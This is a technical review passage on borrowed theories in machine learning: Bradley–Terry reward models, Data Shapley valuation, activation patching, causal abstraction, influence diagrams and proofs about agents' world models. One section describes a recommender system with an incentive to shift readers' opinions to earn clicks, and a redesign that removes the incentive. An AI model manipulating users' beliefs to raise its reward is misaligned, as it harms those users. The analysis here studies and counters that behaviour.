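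More recent work tends to build on the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines it with scores for separate objectives, and proves that reducing the error in individual scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the model misorders a pair. This proof again assumes that every response has a true score, so it doesn't help when annotators disagree about what makes a response good.

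To choose between these methods, a developer would need to train policies on the same human judgments with the same compute, push each one equally far from the starting model, and have new people judge the results, reporting separate figures for groups that disagree. A much easier first step is to record who made each judgment and under which instructions. The reward model can then take this otherwise hidden context as an input, and if the three-response check fails, the developer can rerun it within each group to see whether pooling caused the failure.

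## Making an exact quantity computable: Shapley values

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, which takes little compute to fit but may be false, Shapley values rest on a theorem that holds for any way of scoring sets of training examples, whether or not the loss is convex. But calculating them exactly takes far too many training runs, so researchers use approximations that need less compute.

### The formula and its axioms

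Let $D$ be a training set of $n$ examples, and let $V(S)$ be the score, such as accuracy on held-out data, of a model trained only on the subset $S$. The Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The numerator is what $i$ adds to $S$. The formula averages this over all subsets of each size and then over the sizes, which gives the same number as averaging over every order in which the examples could be added.

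If the score with no data is zero, this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset get equal values.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum, such as a total over test questions, an example's value is the sum of its values for the parts.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the full dataset.

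Suppose that A and B are duplicates and C is a different example.

| Training subset | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A, B or AB | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 |
| AC, BC or ABC | 0.8 |

A adds 0.6 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.3, as is B's. C always adds 0.2, and the three values add up to 0.8. Leave-one-out retraining gives A and B zero and C 0.2. Removing A alone doesn't lower the score, but deleting both duplicates because of those zeros would cut it from 0.8 to 0.2.

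In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed Shapley values for training data under the name Data Shapley. Leave-one-out satisfies the first three axioms, although Ghorbani and Zou list them as conditions of fairness and say that it fails them. It fails only efficiency, since its values here add up to 0.2. The uniqueness argument for Shapley values therefore depends on wanting values that add up to the total. This requirement makes sense for dividing a payment, but less obviously for finding bad data.

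Three examples have only eight subsets, but 50 have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Training once on each subset would take about 36 million years at one run per second.

### Sampling orderings

Ghorbani and Zou put the examples in a random order, train on the first, then on the first two, and so on, and record how much each added example changes the score. They repeat this with new random orders and average the changes for each example. To save time, they stop partway through an order once the score is within a chosen tolerance of the score from training on the full dataset, and count the remaining examples' contributions as zero.

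Most of the Shapley axioms still hold under the approximation. An example that never changes the score gets zero, and the values add up to the full score within the tolerance. Apart from the effect of stopping early, linearity holds if the same orderings are used for every part of the score. Symmetry holds only on average. The single ordering A, B, C, for instance, gives A 0.6 and B nothing, even though the two are interchangeable.

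*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) shows that $r^2 \ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ orderings are enough to estimate one example's value to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $r$ is the range of that example's contributions. Take 50 examples whose contributions all lie between 0 and 1. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 orderings are enough, or about 37,000 training runs. But the values add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.02, less than half the allowed error. Reducing the error to 0.002 raises the bound to about 23 million runs. This is a worst-case bound, and real contributions usually vary less, but it shows why sampling alone doesn't make the method practical for large models.

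Shapley values estimated by sampling worked well for finding mislabelled data on small models. Ghorbani and Zou took three datasets with wrong labels, used a different type of model for each, and inspected the examples in order of value, lowest first. Inspecting by Shapley value uncovered the errors with the fewest inspections, while leave-one-out did about as badly as random inspection on two of the three models.

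### Cheap stand-in models

Another approach replaces the model with a stand-in, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar training examples. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) cites an algorithm that computes this classifier's Shapley values exactly. These values satisfy all four axioms, but for the stand-in's score, not the original model's. A single mislabelled example might change a nearest-neighbour prediction that a large network would still get right. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object that nobody knows how closely such stand-ins approximate the original learning algorithm, or how to interpret their values if the approximation is poor.

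### Data Shapley in one training run

Wang and colleagues instead treat each update of an ordinary training run as a small game of its own. The players are the examples in the batch. A subset's score is how much the loss on a chosen validation example would fall if only that subset contributed to the update. They add up each example's values over all the updates. Because each update is small, they can approximate the loss by a straight line, and the total becomes

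$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{val}}, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_t),$$

where the sum covers the updates whose batch includes $z$. An example gets credit when its gradient lines up with the validation example's gradient. The same formula had already appeared as the ideal version of an earlier method, TracIn, so nobody needed Shapley's theorem to find it.

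A second-order version also accounts for the other examples in the batch. Suppose the validation loss is $\theta^2/2$, $\theta$ is 1, the step length is 0.1, and the duplicates A and B each have a gradient of 1. Together they move $\theta$ to 0.8, which lowers the loss by 0.18. The straight-line formula gives each 0.1, for a total of 0.2, which is slightly too much. The second-order version gives each 0.09. If A had been alone in the batch, it would have received 0.095.

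All four axioms hold for these small games, up to the error in approximating the loss. When the axioms are judged against retraining instead, linearity still holds for sums of validation losses, and the values add up to about the total fall in loss during the run. Symmetry can fail, because A and its copy B may appear in different batches and get different values. An example that would make no difference to any retrained model can also get a nonzero value because it affected the loss partway through the run. Wang and colleagues see the dependence on one run as an advantage, since people usually want to know what contributed to the model they have.

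They tested the method on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The straight-line version ran almost as fast as ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. Retraining without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Influence functions, which they calculated only for the model's last linear layers, did slightly worse.

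They also asked GPT-4 to rewrite training texts and checked where each original ranked among about 320,000 texts. When the new text shared only a topic with the original, the original's average rank was 142 with the second-order version, 292 with influence functions and about 20,900 with keyword search. When the new text was a heavy paraphrase, keyword search did best, with an average rank of 1.6 against 32. These averages come from only three groups of texts.

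The loss approximation was fairly accurate. On random subsets of a batch, the typical error was under 10% for the straight-line version and under 4% for the second-order one. But this check covers only single updates that follow the plain gradient, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their model with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update using past gradients.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that mismatch in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. The original formula's values had a correlation of 0.84 with the true effect of single Adam updates, compared with above 0.99 for a version corrected for Adam. In a comparison across separate training runs, the original formula's correlation was only about 0.11. Training with the corrected version ran at about 95% of normal speed. On a sentiment task, removing the lowest-valued 10% of the data gave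 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%. With 20% removed, the advantage shrank to about three of the 872 validation sentences.

Ding and colleagues also repeated the rewriting test with a smaller model and about 1,000 texts. For near-copies, the original formula ranked the source 166th on average, compared with first in the GPT-2 experiment. The corrected version gave the source an average rank of 3.4, and keyword search ranked it first every time. Differences in the model and data may explain why the original formula's results differ between the two experiments. Neither experiment compares the one-run values with values from retraining.

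The method also requires the validation data before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) stresses. A researcher who notices a worrying reply from a finished model can apply the method only approximately, and only if someone saved intermediate versions of the model.

### Computational error and a mismatched question

All these approximations can introduce computational error, which is the gap between the number a procedure returns and the exact quantity it approximates. More samples or better numerical methods can reduce this error, but a more accurate calculation won't help if the exact quantity is not what the user needs.

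The Shapley values in the example with duplicates are exact. Suppose someone can keep only two examples and picks the two with the highest Shapley values, A and B. Together they score 0.6, while a random pair scores 0.73 on average. Shapley values are fair shares of the credit for the full dataset, but selecting by them here gives a worse subset than random selection does on average.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that in practice, too, selecting data by Data Shapley can be no better than selecting at random unless the subsets' scores have a suitable structure. Data Shapley is optimal if each example has a fixed worth and a subset's score rises with the total worth of its examples. Duplicates violate this condition. Mislabelled examples come closer to meeting it because they do harm almost regardless of which other examples are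 in the subset, which helps explain Ghorbani and Zou's good results.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called NASH. NASH calculates a separate Shapley value for every validation example, then builds the subset one training example at a time, with diminishing credit for validation examples that the subset already covers. Suppose there are ten validation questions. Training examples A and B are each enough to answer the same six, and C is enough to answer two others. Once the subset contains A, B is mostly redundant, so NASH picks C next if the credit diminishes fast enough.

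NASH did better than ordinary Data Shapley and random selection at every subset size reported, in tests that ranged from logistic regression to fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The separate values require almost no extra computation, because the same training runs provide them. The improvement therefore came from using the values better, not from calculating them more accurately, which is good evidence that the original failures were largely due to applying the values to a question they didn't fit.

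The Shapley value may still be the right quantity for dividing payments. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes this use, fair compensation, from ranking and selection, for which newer variants were designed. But someone still has to decide whether the axioms describe fairness. For example, A's owner would have received 0.6 before B existed, but a stranger who uploads B, a copy of A, takes half of that.

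### Shapley values as explanations

Shapley values can also divide a model's output among its input features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that this requires a score for each subset of features, but the model needs every feature to run. One option is to average the model's output over the values the missing features usually take, given the known ones. This can credit a feature the model ignores if it correlates with one the model uses. The other option is to fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. This feeds the model impossible combinations, and a developer can exploit its behaviour on them to hide discrimination.

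Redundant features also cause problems. Suppose a prediction depends on income and debt together, and neither is informative alone. Each gets half the credit. If the data also include the same income in another currency, the first option gives debt two thirds of the credit and each income column one sixth, even though the predictions haven't changed.

Another of Kumar and colleagues' examples has only one feature, so the exact Shapley value is easy to calculate. The model's output is $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and a person with $x=1$ gets 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. An output of 2 is the maximum, so a higher $x$ would not help this person, though they might conclude from the Shapley value that it would. A second model with output $2x$ also has an average of 0 and gives this person 2, so the Shapley value is the same.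 But raising $x$ to 1.5 lowers the first model's output to 1.75 and raises the second's to 3.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. The popular package SHAP uses such a method, based on Shapley values. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for typical neural networks, no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee better than random guessing about what happens when a feature changes. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this kind of inference is unreliable in general.

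The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about the models people usually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets and found that the methods could fail there too. They recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model many times with changed inputs. In the one-feature example, a single run at $x=1.5$ distinguishes the two models.

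### How to validate an approximation

Researchers have checked other approximations, including EK-FAC and posterior sampling, against exact values on small cases. The same procedure works for Shapley values and for most other quantities that take too much compute to calculate exactly.

1. Compute the exact quantity on a small case. Twelve training examples need 4,096 training runs, which is feasible for a small model. Repeat the calculation with new random seeds to see how well the exact values agree with each other, since no approximation can be expected to agree with them much better. Then use the exact values for the intended decision, such as choosing which examples to keep, and compare the result with a simple baseline. If the exact values lose, the question is mismatched and there is no point in approximating them.
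2. Run the approximation on the same case and compare sizes, ranks and the resulting decisions. Include a duplicate and an example that should have no effect, because these show quickly whether symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold.
3. Enlarge the case in one respect at a time: more examples, a bigger model, longer training or a different optimiser. Twenty examples already need about a million runs, but twelve large blocks of data still need only 4,096. Ghorbani and Zou valued whole health centres in this way, although they sampled orderings. Beyond the reach of exact calculation, a long sampling run with a known margin of error can serve as the reference.
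4. Record where agreement breaks and find out which change broke it. If the ranks match for 100 updates but not for 1,000, use the approximation only for short runs until someone has fixed the cause. If they still match at the largest size that anyone can check, report that size along with the results, because any use on a bigger model is an extrapolation.

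## Testing a causal theory by intervention: mediation analysis and influence diagrams

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended changing an input and rerunning the model instead of trusting an attribution. Researchers can also change a component inside the network, and causal mediation analysis defines what they measure when they do. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, and researchers later gave their arrows a causal meaning. Work on these diagrams has produced clean theorems but far fewer experiments on real models than mediation analysis has.

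### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose again that a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. Let $M_1$ be the blood pressure a patient would have with the drug and $M_0$ the one they would have without it. Let $Y_{x,m}$ be the patient's outcome when $x$ says whether they take the drug (1 or 0) and their blood pressure is $m$. Averaged over patients, the effects are

$$\text{total} = Y_{1,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}, \qquad \text{direct} = Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}, \qquad \text{indirect} = Y_{0,M_1} - Y_{0,M_0}.$$

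For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but keeps the blood pressure they would have had without it. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but has the blood pressure it would have given them.

Researchers cannot observe either combination in the same patient, so they have to infer both from other patients. They usually assume that no unmeasured factor influences any two of the drug, the blood pressure and the outcome, and that the drug does not affect any common cause of blood pressure and outcome. Assigning the drug at random rules out hidden causes of who takes it, but blood pressure is not assigned at random. Patients who exercise may have both lower blood pressure and healthier hearts, and the analysis will then attribute some of the effect of exercise to blood pressure. If the drug also gives people the energy to exercise, even measuring exercise may not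 fix the problem.

### Copying an activation between runs

With a neural network, a researcher can create the missing combination by activation patching. They run the network on one input and save a component's activation, which is the number or list of numbers it computes. Then they run the network on another input, replace the same component's activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the network continue. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that a network can be run on the same input under any intervention, whereas researchers can observe only one outcome for each patient.

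The researcher then no longer needs the assumptions about hidden common causes. The researcher sets both the input and the activation, so no outside factor can influence them, and the network's computation is a complete and known causal graph.

In an invented example, a network completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" or "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and we measure the probability of "Paris" when the only alternative is "Rome". Only components A and B respond to the landmark.

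| Activation of A | Activation of B | Probability of "Paris" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | Colosseum | 1.8% | −4 |
| Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | 88.1% | 2 |
| Colosseum | Eiffel Tower | 50.0% | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower | 99.8% | 6 |

Changing the landmark raises the probability by 98 percentage points in total. The indirect effect through A is 86 points, and the direct effect, which here goes through B, is 48. These add up to 134, so they are not shares of the total. In log-odds, the indirect effect is 6 and the direct effect is 4, which add up to the total of 10.

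The direction of the patch matters too. Putting A's Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run raises the probability by 86 points, but putting its Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run lowers it by only 50. Both numbers are correct, so a claim about A's importance needs to specify the direction and scale.

### Two early results

Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias. In their running example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after the prompt "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then measured how much of the effect of such changes passed through particular neurons and attention heads.

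To test the attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, patching ten of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected came from two neighbouring layers. This is weaker evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few heads than it seems, because many of the other heads reduced the effect. Ten heads can therefore match the net result even if the rest have substantial effects in opposite directions. As a control, the researchers tested a network with random weights and found no similar pattern.

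In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used mediation analysis to study how a language model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the representation of the subject so that the model usually failed to give the correct answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its value from the run without noise. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the subject's last token, recovered up to 8.7 of those points. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers help recall facts, and developed a method for editing a fact by changing the weights of one such block.

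### What patching leaves open

The edits often worked, which seemed to confirm the location. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact was easier to edit in the layers where restoring the state had the largest effect. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the size of that effect and editing success was close to zero. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result for that fact did, and edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

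The tracing results can still be correct. They show where restoring an activation brings an answer back, but someone editing the network needs to know which weights to change to get a different answer. As with Shapley values in data selection, a measurement can be correct without being the one the user needs. In terms of the four levels of payoff, mediation analysis succeeded as a method, but the prediction people drew from it failed.

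Patching can also put the network into states that it never reaches by itself. The noise that Meng and colleagues add creates inputs that don't correspond to any word. Even in the invented example, no real prompt gives A its Eiffel Tower activation and B its Colosseum activation. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a chosen direction in activation space can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, which makes it look as if the network normally uses that direction. Using pairs of prompts that differ in one word probably keeps the network closer to its normal states than noise or zeros do, but it doesn't remove the problem.

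The researcher also has to decide what counts as a component. Medical researchers measure blood pressure because they already know it matters. A network has neurons, attention heads and layers, but a concept might be spread over fifty neurons that also do other things. Patching each neuron individually could show almost nothing, while patching the whole layer would change too much to be informative.

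*Causal abstraction* is meant to get around this by starting from a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example that the network identifies the landmark and then looks up its city. The researcher searches for a map between the network's activations and the variable "city", then swaps that variable's value between runs and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis implies.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this test can match any network to any algorithm if the map can be any function. Roughly, this is because the activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, so a flexible enough map can compute the city itself and write back whichever activation produces the desired output. Sutter and colleagues found maps that scored 100% on language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

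Requiring the map to be linear makes the test harder to pass, but the test then assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which also needs evidence. Anyone who uses the test should repeat it on a network with random weights, as Vig and colleagues did with their own test. If it succeeds there too, the map is probably computing the algorithm instead of the network.

### Attribution patching

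Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes too much compute if a model has millions of them. Attribution patching approximates the result with a straight line:

$$\text{effect of the patch} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,\big(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $h$ is the activation and $M$ the measure of the output. One backward pass provides the slopes for every component at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a version for the connections between components that needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total, while an earlier automatic method needs a forward pass for each connection it tests.

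In the invented example, suppose A's activation is 0 for the Colosseum and 1 for the Eiffel Tower, and the log-odds rise in a straight line between them. Starting from the Colosseum run, the approximation predicts that patching A will raise the probability of "Paris" by 10.6 points, but the true rise is 86. Starting from the Eiffel Tower run, it predicts a fall of 1.5 points instead of 50. Both estimates are too small because the probability barely responds to small changes in A when it is close to 0% or 100%. If $M$ is the log-odds, the approximation gives the correct size of the change, which is 6.

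Using log-odds removes only the curve at the output, and a real network also has curves inside. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, reported in 2023 that it agreed well with exact patching for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but poorly for the activations of a whole layer. In 2024, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified two ways it misses important components. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token has a slope close to zero, even if a large change would redirect it. A component's positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel in the estimate, so that a small error hides a real effect. Kramár and colleagues reduced these errors by recalculating the attention weights exactly and by blocking some of the paths along which effects cancel.

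The errors are often omissions, so exact patching of only the top-scoring components isn't a sufficient check. A researcher should follow the general procedure described for Shapley values and also patch a random sample of the low-scoring components.

### Patching in 2026

Patching is now a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Researchers mostly use it to find *circuits*, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe automatic methods that remove connections one at a time, rank them by attribution, or use gradient descent to learn which ones can be removed. The circuits found by gradient descent tend to be smaller but depend more on chance and on the training settings.

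Another approach replaces some of the model's blocks with an approximation made of features that are active only occasionally, then traces effects between these features. This can explain a single reply in units that are easier to understand. However, the resulting circuit partly describes the approximation instead of the model, which introduces the same kind of error that stand-in models cause for Shapley values.

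Researchers commonly test whether a circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit gets activations from another prompt. Barez and colleagues think a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because networks have redundant pathways. They say a circuit explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, but cite no study for this figure.

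They also complain that papers often show hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines. Their proposed protocol includes disabling random sets of components of the same size, repeating the analysis with other seeds and paraphrased prompts, and checking whether the intervention damages unrelated behaviours. These requirements are sensible, but the field still needed them written down six years after Vig and colleagues' paper.

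### Incentives in an influence diagram

An influence diagram has three types of node: chance nodes (uncertain events), decision nodes and utility nodes (the payoff). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats every arrow as causal, except for arrows into a decision, which show what the agent knows.

One example is a system that recommends posts. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the reader's original opinions to a model of those opinions, which the system takes as input when it chooses posts. Arrows also run from the posts and the original opinions to the reader's later opinions, and from the posts and the later opinions to clicks, which are the system's utility.

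Everitt and colleagues say that the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the later opinions if it can get more utility by changing them. Suppose that provocative posts get clicks 20% of the time and neutral posts 10%, so an optimal system chooses provocative ones. Suppose also that a reader who saw provocative posts but kept the opinions they would have had after neutral ones would click only 12% of the time. The incentive exists because 12% differs from 20%. This difference is an indirect effect, with the posts in place of the drug and the reader's opinions in place of blood pressure.

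Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that does not require these percentages. For a diagram with one decision, some choice of numbers creates an incentive to control $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Here, such a path goes from posts to later opinions to clicks. The original opinions are not on such a path because the system cannot change them, although it would benefit from doing so.

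Developers can also use the criterion to redesign the system. If they reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the reader's original preferences, the path through later opinions disappears. That model has to be right about those preferences, and Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how readers respond to each post on its own. The posts may still change people's opinions as a side effect, because the theorem rules out only changing them as a means to more reward.

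### What the user has to supply

The diagram is the most obvious input to an incentive analysis. In mediation analysis, the network's computation provides the causal graph, but someone has to draw the influence diagram that connects posts, opinions and clicks. Everitt and colleagues argue that many arrows follow from how the developer builds the system and its objective. This is true of the arrows into the reward, but much less true of those that describe how the reader responds to posts. If the diagram omits a real path, the theorem will rule out an incentive that the real system has, even though its conclusion is correct for the diagram.

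The analysis also assumes an agent that optimises. The definition requires every optimal policy to show the effect, so it describes what an ideal agent would gain from doing and leaves open whether a particular trained network has learned to do it. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Almost any system that talks to people has some path through their beliefs to its reward, so a developer with a long list of possible incentives can't tell from the diagram which to worry about.

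### From good performance to a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reason in the opposite direction, from an agent's performance to what it must have learned. They prove that if an agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility.

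Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one lowers its utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 4, so it should carry one if the chance of rain is above 25%. We tell the agent that with probability $q$ someone will force the weather to be dry, and will otherwise leave it alone. If the chance of rain without this intervention is $p$, it is now $(1-q)p$. We then raise $q$ until the agent leaves the umbrella at home. If it switches at $q = 0.5$, then $0.5p = 0.25$, so its behaviour implies a 50% chance of rain without the intervention. We repeat the procedure after telling the agent that someone has forced the barometer to read "low". If it still switches at $q = 0.5$, it is choosing as if the barometer has no effect on rain.

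The theorem has several premises:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter for utility. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, but most actions an AI agent takes do change something.
- The best choice depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent copes with every *local* change to every variable, such as fixing or shifting its value, and with every random mixture of such changes.
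- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If its utility is slightly below the maximum, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, though weak causal links may be lost. Richens and Everitt tested the recovery on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. They also expected that the premise about the decision could be dropped, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to decisions that affect the environment.

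The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* raises two objections, one of which is that the agent receives a description of each change directly, whereas a real agent has to notice it through its senses. Richens and Everitt have a good answer. Adapting to a change is easier for an agent that knows about it, so an agent that has to notice the change itself needs at least the same knowledge.

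The post's other objection is that the term "world model" suggests a part of the agent that represents the world and that the agent uses to make decisions, while the theorem is only about behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the umbrella choices even if the agent contains nothing that resembles one. The objection seems right, and it limits how useful the theorem is for interpretability. Patching might help, because it can test whether a particular component carries the information and whether the output depends on it.

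The premise about robustness is probably the bigger obstacle. No deployed system handles every change to every variable, so the theorem is easier to use in reverse. It then implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under some change, though it doesn't identify which one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to changes with competence at many goals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, and the rules never change. If the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, an observer can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

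$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the bound is 0.75 when $n = 2$, which is vacuous, and 0.07 when $n = 101$. For a rare event with $P = 0.01$, the bound at $n = 101$ is 0.015, which is larger than $P$, so the agent might not know that the event can happen. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict accidents with a model extracted from an agent. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that care only about the next step don't need such a model.

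The experiment used an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was uninformative, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agent mastered longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) helps explain this by proving a bound that needs only good average performance on a set of test goals. The bound covers what would follow from each action, but not counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular past case if the agent had acted differently.

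### Measuring goals in real models

The incentive criterion assumes an agent that optimises, so it would help to measure how closely a real model resembles one. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring this by how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it maximises some utility function, and they tried the measure in small simulated environments.

In 2025, a group that included Everitt and Richens tested language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They measured each model's ability on subtasks, calculated how well it could do on the full task if it fully used those abilities, and compared this with its actual performance. Most models fell short, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. A model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks. So the assumption of optimality was false for most of these models, but researchers can measure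 how far a model falls short of it.

These tests do not yet measure an incentive, because they gave the models an explicit goal. The developer of the recommender wants to know whether training has produced an unrequested tendency to change readers' opinions.

### How much the experiment explains

Patching gives a result within seconds on a small open model, and that result can contradict the researcher's hypothesis. Hase and colleagues could test a popular interpretation because the results of both the tracing and the edits were numerical. Someone who doubts an influence diagram can usually do little more than draw another one. This probably explains much of why patching has been adopted more widely than influence diagrams.

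Fast experiments can't explain everything. Mediation analysis came with a causal graph that nobody had to defend, which would have helped even if experiments had been slow. The two borrowed theories also serve different people. An influence diagram is most useful before anyone builds the system, and a developer who drops a bad objective because of one has no result to publish. The borrowed theory also doesn't deserve all the credit for patching, since a curious engineer might well try copying an activation to see what happens without having read Pearl. The theory's clearest contribution is the distinction between direct and indirect effects, which shows why patching in the two directions can give different results.

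A fairer comparison would test influence diagrams experimentally too. A researcher could train one recommender on clicks and another on predicted clicks, using simulated readers whose opinions respond to what they see, and use the diagrams to predict beforehand which variables each system will try to control. The researcher could then hold the readers' opinions fixed during training and check whether the first system stops choosing provocative posts. The correct diagram would be known from the simulation, so a failed prediction would cast doubt on the assumption that trained systems optimise.

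## Reporting the assumptions that fail

Large language models violate the convexity assumption, never have unlimited data, and learn from people who don't choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. The researchers who borrowed theories with these assumptions usually state them in their papers, but often where few readers will see them. They test the assumptions less often than they state them.

### A record of nine papers

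For each theory, the record covers an early paper that brought it into deep learning, a prominent follow-up and a paper from 2025 or 2026. The papers on influence functions are *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) and the studies by Grosse and colleagues and by Sindlinger and colleagues. The early paper on preference models is by Christiano and colleagues. The follow-up, *B-Pref* (2021), presents a benchmark that tests reward learning with simulated annotators who make mistakes, and the recent paper, *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), uses people's comparisons to guide an agent as it learns a variety of behaviours. The papers on singular learning theory are *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020), Lau and colleagues' paper on the local learning coefficient, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity*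 (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025).

| Paper | States the assumption | Tests what happens when it fails | Qualifies its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Yes | Yes, on one very small network | Partly |
| Grosse and colleagues | Yes | No, changes the target instead | Yes, but not in the abstract |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by retraining | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Indirectly, through performance on tasks | Has little need to |
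| *B-Pref* | Yes | Yes, with simulated mistakes | Yes, warns of poor inference |
| *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* | Only as a formula | Not where it introduces the formula | Not where it draws the conclusion |
| Murfet and colleagues | Yes | Partly, on small networks | Yes |
| Lau and colleagues | Yes | Partly, on networks with known values | Yes |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Yes | Indirectly, by compressing models | Yes, but most strongly in appendices |

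Nine papers cannot show how often failed assumptions go unreported, especially as prominent papers probably get more scrutiny than most. Daniel Murfet co-wrote all three papers on singular learning theory, so the candour in them may reflect the habits of one group.

### What the papers disclosed

Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss and warn in their abstract that the theory "breaks down" for non-convex models. They also tested such a model, an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. They added damping, removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86.

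That result is impressive, but each retraining run started from the trained parameters, so the test left out the warm-start gap. Bae and colleagues later found that this gap was one of the three largest sources of mismatch. The network was also about 20 million times smaller than the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied.

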